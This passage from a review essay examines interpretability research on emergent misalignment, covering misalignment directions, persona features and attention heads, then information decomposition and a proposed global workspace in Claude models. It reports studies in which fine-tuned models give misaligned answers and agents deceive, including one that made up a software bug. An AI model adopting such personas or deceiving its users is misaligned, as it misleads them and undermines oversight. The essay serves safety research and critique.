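The last row is a bigger problem for the macro-variable than the low similarity is. Suppose u is the code direction and v the medical one. Ablating u changes h·v by (h·u)(u·v), which is small if u and v are nearly perpendicular. Yet the rate of misaligned answers more than tripled, so the ablation must have worked mainly through something other than the value of h·v at that layer. That value is therefore not enough to predict how misaligned the model will be. However, this is a single comparison, without a random direction as a control.

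It also conflicts with other evidence that the toxic persona feature was active in the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, although that model's pattern of features differed most from the rest. This may be because v is a difference of averages. The misaligned answers of a model trained on code may differ from its aligned ones in format and subject as well as in malice, and v would include all of these differences. Li and colleagues found that changing the format while keeping the content, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

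### Adding and removing it before any fine-tuning

Nadaf avoided the problem of mixed differences by extracting a direction from text that was identical in both conditions. Qwen2.5-14B processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious, so any difference in activations reflected the description. Nadaf did this in four domains and kept four dimensions out of 5,120 for each. The four subspaces overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones. The programming subspace shared in this overlap, contrary to what the Olmo result would suggest.

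All of this happened before any fine-tuning. Nadaf then tested whether the shared subspace was needed for emergent misalignment and whether it was enough to produce it.

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace of equal size removed | 27.5% |
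| Not fine-tuned, with the subspace direction added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |
| Not fine-tuned, with a random vector of equal length added | None |

These are large effects, but the model with the subspace removed also failed to learn the bad advice itself, and its score for following the training examples fell from 0.90 to zero. The removal may therefore have prevented the model from acting as a reckless adviser at all, rather than keeping a narrow lesson from spreading. The random subspace was also a weak control because it probably carried less of the model's normal activity. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, so either the rest arises outside the subspace or removal at that stage is a weaker intervention.

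A few numbers describe the change in activations well, but Nadaf found no equally simple way to locate its causes in the weights. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along the subspace instead of removing it from the activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Subtracting the corresponding part of the weight change after training did not reduce misalignment either, since that part made up only 0.3% of the total change.

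### The heads that write the direction

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for those causes among attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and computed a misalignment direction for each version. They took the output of one head from a fine-tuned model, put it in the original model, and measured how far this moved the activation in layer 23 towards that version's misalignment direction. They did this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and ranked the heads by the size of the shift. The same three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

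For the behavioural test, they did the reverse and replaced the output of each fine-tuned model's five chosen heads with the original model's output. The last column below compares their averages for the movement that the five heads together produced in the original model and the whole movement that fine-tuning produced.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced | Share of the movement from the five heads |
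|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 22% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 48% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 52% |

For finance and sports, five heads account for about half of the movement along the direction, and replacing them removes about three-quarters of the misaligned answers. The heads matter less for medicine. They are also partly interchangeable between models. Haseeb and Tahir found that transplanting the output of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' normal effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

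This is the closest thing so far to a circuit for emergent misalignment, but it identifies where the heads are without explaining what they compute. A head's output may also differ only because its input differs, in which case the cause is earlier in the network. The behavioural test used nine questions, and the authors do not claim that the five heads form a complete or minimal circuit. They tested the five heads together and did not report whether the separate effects add up to the joint effect.

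### From one direction to many answers

Nobody has yet explained in similar detail what happens after the direction. Someone who steers GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature adds the same vector whatever the question is. By the additive formula for logits, the vector's direct contribution to a token y is

c(w·v)/ρ

where w is the output vector for y and ρ is the final scale. Apart from ρ, this is the same for every prompt. The tokens that the feature favours most in this direct way include "killing", "attackers" and "executions". A constant bonus for some tokens could tip the balance between answers that a prompt already makes plausible, but it's hard to see how it could produce a plan for a Ponzi scheme in one conversation and praise for a dictator in another. Later layers probably combine the persona with the subject of the question. If so, the effect depends on an interaction between the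 two, like the one between the query and the key in the example about Aunt Sally.

Researchers could measure the vector's direct effect by adding the vector while holding the outputs of all later components at their normal values. The rest of its effect would come from how those components respond. Attribution graphs could then trace those responses, though only for one prompt at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest that understanding how the features interact with inputs and outputs may require circuit-level work.

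Whether analysis by parts missed this structure also depends on how one divides the system, which is Wimsatt's point. The misalignment direction spans thousands of neurons, so it is global if the parts are neurons, but much of it is a single feature in the OpenAI dictionary. Even with that dictionary, the researchers needed more than a list of parts. To choose among its 2.1 million features, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning and relied on already knowing which behaviour to look for. As a partial test of doing without that knowledge, they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, and the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100.

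Some of the best predictions come from the training data. For each of 822 prompts, Li and colleagues measured how far its activation in the original model was from the average activation of the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model gave worse answers to prompts closer to that average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. They computed this correlation on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

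Li and colleagues take their result as evidence against the persona explanation. In models that were only told to be evil, bad answers had no consistent relation to distance from the training data, with correlations ranging from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. This shows that fine-tuning does not simply make a model adopt an evil character on every prompt. But a persona feature could still produce the effect if fine-tuning activates it more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. Researchers could check this by measuring the feature at different distances.

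### Should researchers start at the top?

The success of such directions bears on a wider dispute about where to start when studying neural networks. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for starting with representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Neural networks are complex systems, with vast numbers of components joined by weak nonlinear connections, and scientists rarely study such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for instance, do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, in which researchers locate the representation of something like honesty and then monitor or change it. Soligo and colleagues' work with a misalignment direction is an example of this approach.

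The analogy with meteorology is reasonable as advice about where to look first. Emergent misalignment supports it, because researchers could steer the behaviour well before they had identified any attention heads. But pressure and temperature have a known relation to molecules, which helps explain when the usual laws fail. Nobody has worked out a comparable relation for the misalignment direction.

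Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for people to understand must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. One participant in the forum dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* raises a similar worry, estimating that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance could miss everything that distinguished GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. Another replies that explaining an important part of what a model does may be useful enough.

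This objection applies to top-down summaries at least as much as to circuits, since a single direction is an extremely short explanation. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, which barely changed their meaning, but the average badness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. The misalignment direction predicted these changes well in one model (correlation 0.69) but poorly in two others (0.34 and −0.06). A direction fitted to predict bad answers did better (0.53 to 0.75) but still left much of the variation unexplained.

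They also criticise the record of mechanistic work, pointing out that Google DeepMind had just made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results, including a failure to beat a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The month after their essay appeared, Wang and colleagues published the persona features and reported that sparse autoencoders had let them progress faster than simpler representation engineering had. Soligo and colleagues found a comparable direction with one subtraction, so the research on emergent misalignment doesn't clearly favour either method.

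They also argue that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, so the organisation of the components must explain more than the components do in isolation. Circuit researchers can accept this, because the robustness counts against studying components one at a time but not against studying them together with their connections. GPT-2 small, for example, still found the indirect object without its main name mover heads, and the explanation involved how particular later heads respond to those heads.

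Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that higher-level analysis is often enough to predict a system's behaviour, and that looking at lower levels can be unnecessary or misleading. Even when this is true, the lower level may still explain the behaviour. In the Game of Life, a glider's position and shape predict its path, but the rule for single cells explains why it moves. Computational irreducibility does not rule out such explanations, since it limits prediction and not explanation in hindsight. For emergent misalignment, higher-level analysis is also only partly enough for prediction, as the ablation of the code direction shows. An engineer may need only the direction to suppress a known behaviour, but predicting when suppression will fail requires knowing what else affects the answers.

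### Mechanisms and levels

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison with biology. They argue that methods for explaining individual decisions, such as highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a classification, never add up to an understanding of how the whole system works. Biologists gain that kind of understanding by dividing an organism into functional parts, locating each function, intervening, and then combining what they learn into an account of the whole organism. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks in the same way.

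One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers could make it classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label with the word "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label shows that it affected the classification, but not why. The researchers explained the mistake by finding neurons in the network that respond to both the image of a thing and its written name. Someone who knows about these neurons can expect the same mistake with other labels, including in untested situations.

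Emergent misalignment supports the claim that mechanisms can explain general patterns of behaviour, but it gives less support to the claim that mechanistic work supplies the overall picture. Kästner and Crook's main case study, the curve circuit in InceptionV1, covers one function in the network's first five layers. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, from a model's behaviour, and the internal studies followed, so it was not predicted from mechanisms. The persona feature's early rise in models that still passed the behavioural test is better evidence that knowing a model's internals can help researchers spot a problem early, though by then they already knew which feature to watch.

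Part of the disagreement is about what "mechanistic" means. Kästner and Crook count distributed representations as functional parts and representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott contrast the two. The search for persona features was mechanistic from the start under Kästner and Crook's definition. The rest of the disagreement is about whether researchers should expect to connect such features to heads, neurons and weights, and how much effort that is worth.

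In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers need to study neural networks at several levels at once. They use three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level describes what a system does and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register, for example, adds numbers (computational), in decimal or binary (algorithmic), using mechanical or electronic parts (implementation). They argue that each level contributes something the others do not and limits what can be true at the others. On deception by AI systems, they observe that most research has asked which components implement it, and less has asked questions such as what should count as deception.

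The idea that levels constrain one another works well for emergent misalignment. At the computational level, any explanation has to account for the educational control, at least in GPT-4o, and for the effect of distance from the training data. An algorithm that switched on an evil character for every prompt would not account for the effect of distance. At the implementation level, someone could test whether a model trained on insecure code also uses the heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in the three advice models.

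Other parts of the argument are weaker. The claim that no single level gives a complete understanding is nearly true by definition, and it does not help a researcher with limited time choose a level. He and colleagues also write that lower-level descriptions reveal little about behaviour because behaviour is emergent. They argue, for example, that no one could discover a flock's rule "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" by studying one bird. But that rule describes how a single bird responds to the birds around it. A researcher would have to observe several birds together to find it, and could then use it to explain the flock from the behaviour of its members.

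## Synergy between attention heads

Someone who watches several birds together to find a flock's rule is looking for information that no single bird provides. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, can measure such information. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers should use it to decide when an AI system's behaviour is emergent. One of their examples is a study of attention heads in language models.

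The method starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the decomposition divides the sources' joint information into four pieces:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. What a single source tells us about the target therefore consists of two pieces:

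I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

### Exclusive-or and its relatives

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they match. If all four input combinations are equally likely, knowing only X₁ or only X₂ leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each input alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the output, but both together give 1 bit. If no piece can be negative, the redundant and unique pieces must all be zero, so the whole bit is synergistic.

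The table compares exclusive-or with three other targets. Its last column is the interaction term, with information as the score.

| Target | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A bit that both sources contain | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A shared bit, plus the exclusive-or of two private bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two unrelated bits, one from each source | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

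The interaction term equals synergy minus redundancy, so it can be zero when both are present. In the example with the shared bit and the exclusive-or, one bit of synergy cancels one bit of redundancy. Two unrelated bits give the same mutual information values, although each source then seems to contribute one unique bit, with no synergy or redundancy. The decomposition is supposed to distinguish these cases, but mutual information gives only three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule for measuring one of the unknowns, usually redundancy.

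A common rule, minimum mutual information, defines redundancy as the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). It gives the expected answer for the shared bit and the exclusive-or. But it assigns one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy to the two unrelated bits, where most people would see neither.

Other rules give different values for synergy. The output of an AND gate is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With random inputs, each input alone gives 0.31 bits about the output, and both together give 0.81. Under minimum mutual information, the synergy is 0.50 bits. Riedl and Rosas use a different measure, the amount one could disclose about the output without revealing anything about either input by itself, and get 0.31 bits. If independent inputs can have no redundancy, the synergy is only 0.19 bits. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, a 2026 review, includes a proof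 that three plausible conditions together imply this last value.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no measure for splitting mutual information into pieces can preserve all three of its basic properties in those pieces. The first is that information is never negative, and the second is that relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing. The third is the chain rule, by which the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other once the first is known.

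### A test for emergence

Under Riedl and Rosas's criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome of interest. To test for this in a large system, they recommend a quantity that Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Reconciling emergences*. Let V be a macro-variable computed from the parts. Then

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later)

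where the sum runs over all the parts. If Ψ is positive, V predicts its own future better than the parts' separate predictions could account for.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, three bits change at each step to a random arrangement with the same parity, so the number of ones stays odd or stays even. No single bit helps predict the next parity, but the current parity predicts it exactly, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1.

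Redundancy can hide this synergy. Suppose each of the three parts also contains a copy of one shared bit that never changes, and let V consist of that bit and the parity. V now predicts two bits of its own future, and each part predicts only the shared bit. Ψ is therefore 2 − 3 = −1, because it subtracts the shared bit once for each part. The parity is still as synergistic as before. With ten parts, Ψ would be −8. A positive Ψ is evidence of synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive.

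*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the repeated subtraction. The simplest correction for n parts adds back n − 1 times the information that all of them share. In the example, the corrected value is −1 + 2 = 1 with three parts and −8 + 9 = 1 with ten. Further corrections add back the information that smaller groups share. The drawback of these corrections is that they require a redundancy measure, which the original Ψ does not.

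Rosas and colleagues also tried the original Ψ on familiar systems. In the Game of Life, they let two patterns, such as gliders, collide on a grid of 225 cells. With the types of pattern present as V, Ψ was 0.58 bits. In a simulated flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre as V, Ψ was positive only when the birds' tendency to avoid one another was moderate. Without avoidance, the birds circled together, and each bird provided so much information about the centre's future that the sum across birds exceeded the information the centre provided about its own future.

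In the Game of Life, Ψ is positive even though the rule for single cells produces every collision, so a positive Ψ implies little about explanation. Rosas and colleagues say their theory concerns predictive power, not whether something can be explained. They also say its results depend on how one divides the system into parts, as Wimsatt's tests do.

### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy between the attention heads of models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they measured it between experts instead, which are alternative MLPs that the model selects between for each token. The models generated 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts, which ranged from grammar corrections to stories about moral dilemmas. At every token, the researchers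 recorded the norm (length) of each head's output vector.

They then analysed the heads in pairs. The sources were the two heads' norms at one token, and the target was the same two norms at the next token. Because the target also has two parts, they used an extension called integrated information decomposition, which classifies information by its form at both tokens. Each token has four possible forms, which gives 16 combinations. They used two of these, information that was synergistic at both tokens and information that was redundant at both.

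The researchers averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, prompts and tokens, ranked the heads by each, and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, while heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. All the models showed this pattern, including DeepSeek, which uses a mixture of experts. The researchers call the middle layers the synergistic core.

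The core was absent from networks with random weights. In Pythia-1B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, there was no clear pattern at the earliest steps. The hump in the middle layers appeared gradually and then stabilised. The transformer architecture alone therefore does not produce the core, but we cannot tell from this whether the core helps the model or merely accompanies learning.

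Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues adapted their method from Luppi and colleagues' study of the human brain, which found synergy concentrated in regions associated with complex thought, including some that neuroscientists link to a global workspace. In both brains and models, the strongest synergistic connections form a network with short routes between its members, while redundant connections form separate clusters. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence. This claim is much stronger than their evidence supports, since it rests on similar profiles in two kinds of system under the same analysis.

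### Damaging and training the core

To test whether the core matters, the researchers ablated heads cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the intact model's. They used text that the intact model had written, so that early differences could not compound. For comparison, they also ablated heads in random order five times. In all four models tested, ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than ablating heads in random order.

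They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell considerably more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to redundant heads. The smaller drop for redundant heads is expected if the redundancy is real, because other heads would still carry the information that a damaged head had lost.

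But the most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so the tests do not separate the effect of synergy from the effect of position. A better control would be to damage heads that are less synergistic but in the same layers. Self-repair also complicates the comparison, since it may be stronger for some heads than for others.

The last experiment tested whether fine-tuning works better when it targets the core. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, only the most redundant half, or a random half. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own answers, eight at each of 5,000 steps, and training reinforced the better ones. The researchers ran each condition five times for each kind of training. The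 table gives Hedges' g, the difference between two average accuracies divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples.

| Training | Synergistic half compared with random half | Synergistic half compared with redundant half |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 5.0 |

An effect of 5.0 is very large by the usual standards, but it is measured in units of the spread between runs, so a gap of a few percentage points could produce it if the runs in each condition gave nearly identical results. Five runs per condition also leave a lot of uncertainty. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is about 0 to 2.8 for the effect of 1.4 and about 2.5 to 7.5 for the effect of 5.0. The advantage over the redundant half is therefore fairly secure for this model, but the advantage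 over a random half could be small.

The researchers also chose the best checkpoint of each reinforcement-learning run from six evaluations between steps 2,500 and 5,000, using the same benchmark on which they reported the results. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the results for every condition, especially those whose scores fluctuate most, so it could have widened or narrowed the gaps between conditions. Reporting the final checkpoint, or choosing one on separate problems, would avoid this.

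Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of training by citing evidence that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation and reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. On this explanation, the core would matter only for generalisation. This is plausible, but they tested one small model on one subject, and again did not compare heads within the same layers.

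### What the head measurements leave out

The norm of a head's output omits its direction, which determines what the head contributes to the logits. Suppose one head writes a vector u to represent 1 and −u to represent 0, and a second head does the same for another bit. A later MLP could compute the exclusive-or of the two bits, but both norms would be constant, so the analysis would find no synergy. Conversely, two heads could look redundant because both write longer vectors at the ends of sentences, even if the vectors encode different information. The researchers acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. They also left the MLPs out of the analysis, though these contain a large share of a transformer's weights.

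The choice of target is a bigger problem for the claim of emergence. Riedl and Rosas's criterion requires synergistic information about the outcome of interest, but the target here is the same two heads' norms one token later. Two heads' norms could synergistically predict their own future values even if the heads had no influence on the answer. The ablations show that the core as a whole affects the output, but not that the measured synergy is the reason.

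Researchers can also use the model's output as the target. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) studied 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They treated the image and the text as the sources and the model's answer as the target. To find out what each source contributed alone, they replaced the other with noise. Synergy made up a larger share of the information on a test of general visual reasoning than on medical questions, where the models relied more on the text alone. This method measures how the models combine their inputs and does not identify which heads do it, but it is closer to what the criterion requires.

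Pairwise decomposition, like pairwise ablation, can miss effects that take three or more heads. In the parity example, two of the three bits give no more information about the parity than one does. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) also found that interactions among groups can produce synergy that low-order measurements do not reveal. A complete decomposition is infeasible because the number of pieces grows from four for two sources to 18 for three, 7,579 for five and almost eight million for six. Decomposition also has conceptual difficulties, since *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) gives a three-source system in which the pieces cannot add up to the total if the measure meets several standard conditions.

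Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say they measured redundancy with Williams and Beer's original measure, which takes the smaller of the two sources' contributions separately for each value of the target. Riedl and Rosas say the same study used minimum mutual information, although Rosas is an author of both papers. Both measures give one bit of synergy for two unrelated bits, so some of the synergy between heads might come from heads that vary independently. Repeating the analysis with a measure that doesn't do this would show whether the synergistic core still appears. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking results with a second measure from a different family.

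### Explaining exclusive-or with a circuit

Even a perfect measurement of synergy would not show that circuit analysis had failed. Suppose head A writes a bit x₁ into the residual stream and head B writes x₂ in the same direction, so that the stream contains x₁ + x₂. An MLP with two neurons can then compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is 0, 1 or 0 when the sum is 0, 1 or 2. This is exclusive-or. A circuit with both heads, the two neurons and their connections explains the output completely, although each head alone carries 0 bits about it.

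Studying the heads one at a time would still be misleading. Someone who only recorded each head's output would conclude that neither mattered, while someone who ablated them individually would attribute the whole effect to each. This happens with any jointly necessary parts, since removing one eliminates the effect.

The synergy also depends on what counts as a part. The sum x₁ + x₂ is a single number in the residual stream, and it gives the full bit on its own. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) makes the corresponding point that the number of elements interacting in a mechanism depends on the variables used to describe the system.

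Modular addition extends this example, since exclusive-or is modular addition with p = 2. For p = 59, each input alone gives 0 bits of information about the answer, while the two together give 5.9 bits, all of it synergistic. Yet Yip and colleagues could explain how the neurons compute most of the answer by considering the neurons together. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundant to synergistic information. If they are right, synergy would rise as the network forms a circuit that researchers already know how to describe.

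Synergy does not require a mechanism that joins three things at once. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, illustrate this with three spins, each of which tends to point the opposite way from the other two. Each spin has only two possible directions, so at least two of the three must agree. If the couplings are strong enough to rule out all three agreeing, two of the spins together provide 0.33 bits of information about the third, about twice the sum of what each provides separately. The rule contains only pairwise interactions, so a list of those interactions would describe the whole mechanism.

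Stronger evidence would have to show that a description of many heads explains behavior that small circuits cannot. Riedl and Rosas suggest supporting claims about mechanisms by fitting models with interactions of increasing order. For a language model, researchers could try to predict the output from the heads' full output vectors, first treating each head separately, then adding interactions between pairs and triples, and test the predictions on new prompts. If these models predicted poorly but a macro-variable computed from hundreds of heads predicted well, a list of small circuits would leave out useful information.

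Researchers would then need to intervene on that variable. They would also need to rearrange the heads' outputs without changing it, which should make little difference to the answer. This would still be weak emergence, but the variable would summarise the heads' effect in a way that a list of the heads does not. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues have not identified such a variable. They propose measuring synergy token by token to find heads that researchers should study together, which fits well with circuit analysis.

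## A proposed global workspace in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, among others, compare the middle layers of a language model to a global workspace. The idea of a global workspace comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processes, such as those for vision, language and movement, which run in parallel and largely in isolation. They share information through a common store, the workspace. It holds very little at a time, so items compete for entry, but every process can use whatever is in it. Someone who recognises a friend across the street can say her name, remember that he owes her money or start to wave, because the processes for speech, memory and movement can all use that recognition.

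In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that something like a global workspace develops in Anthropic's Claude models, although nobody designed it. Their claim is about how a model's computations share results, so it describes the whole network more directly than a claim about any one computation would. It does not depend on whether models have subjective experience, and they take no position on that question. Some of the researchers also worked on the character-counting study.

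### Finding what a model could say

People can usually report what is in their workspace, so the researchers looked for representations that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect what the model writes, at that position or later. For each layer they compute a matrix

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)]

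where h(t) is the residual stream at that layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. E is the average over positions and over 1,000 short passages of text. If w is the output vector for a token, the token's J-lens vector is v = Jᵀw. The product v·h then estimates how strongly an activation h disposes the model to write that token. Setting J to the identity matrix gives an older method, the logit lens, which ignores everything the later layers do.

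The average matters because a direction can affect a word in only one context. Suppose one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every context, and another raises it by 20 in one context out of a hundred and has no effect elsewhere. Their average effects are 1 and 0.2, so the lens favours the first.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. It is not a separate subspace, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors together typically span the whole stream. Any activation can be split into its J-space part, which is the nearest point in this set, and a remainder. The J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations.

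To test what the vectors do, the researchers exchange one for another. Let the columns of V be the vectors for "spider" and "ant". The amounts of the two in an activation h are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which corrects for any overlap between them. The new activation is

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", h′ contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

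Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some repeated on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by depth from 0 to 100.

### Exchanging words that the model has not written

Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, "spider" ranks high in the J-lens, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet and Opus and 54% for Haiku.

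Exchanging the hidden step ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answer ("8"). If the vector for "spider" had worked only because it already contained some of the vector for "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

The rest of an activation may also carry the concept, so the researchers compared the two parts. They represented each concept by a difference between average activations, which does not involve the lens, and split that vector into its J-space part and the rest. In one test, the model chose an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. The other test used 90 questions with an unstated step. The table shows how often a swap put the new item among the five most likely outputs or made the new answer the most likely.

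| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Question with a hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the concept's variance in the naming test and 10% to 15% in the other test. But the researchers scaled both parts to the same length in the naming test, which made the J-space part nearly four times as large, relative to the remainder, as it normally is. That comparison shows which direction is more effective per unit of length. The last row is better evidence because it shows that most of the remainder's effect depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

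A workspace also has to make the same content available for different purposes. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in the J-space as the model processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. They then tried 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each. Only 76 of the 192 attempts succeeded, including 42 of the 48 with countries and none with numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in directions that the vectors for number words do not match.

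The researchers also tested the theory by training a model. If silent reasoning uses representations of things the model might say, then training it to respond differently when interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. They took unfinished tasks, added a request for reflection, and trained Haiku only on answers that applied ethical principles. In one test, an agent had made up a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Haiku's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though the test did not ask for reflection. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. In a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive.

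### Computations that bypass the J-space

The J-space can be a selective store only if some of a model's computation bypasses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet eight passages in various languages and replaced the name of the language in the J-space, for example "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" ranked high in the J-lens in all of these tasks, so its presence there did not mean that the model was using it.

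When Sonnet continued fixed-width text, almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping character counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for a line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore uses a character count for line breaks without the J-space, and it can bring that count into the J-space when a question requires it.

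In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. When the range of layers was widest, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text was almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarising and trivia questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

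These results do not fit a simple division between reasoning and routine work. Anthropic's summary says that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the fall on trivia questions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest defining automatic processing in a model as processing that does not depend on the J-space, but this definition could not also be evidence that automatic tasks bypass it.

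### Layers and capacity

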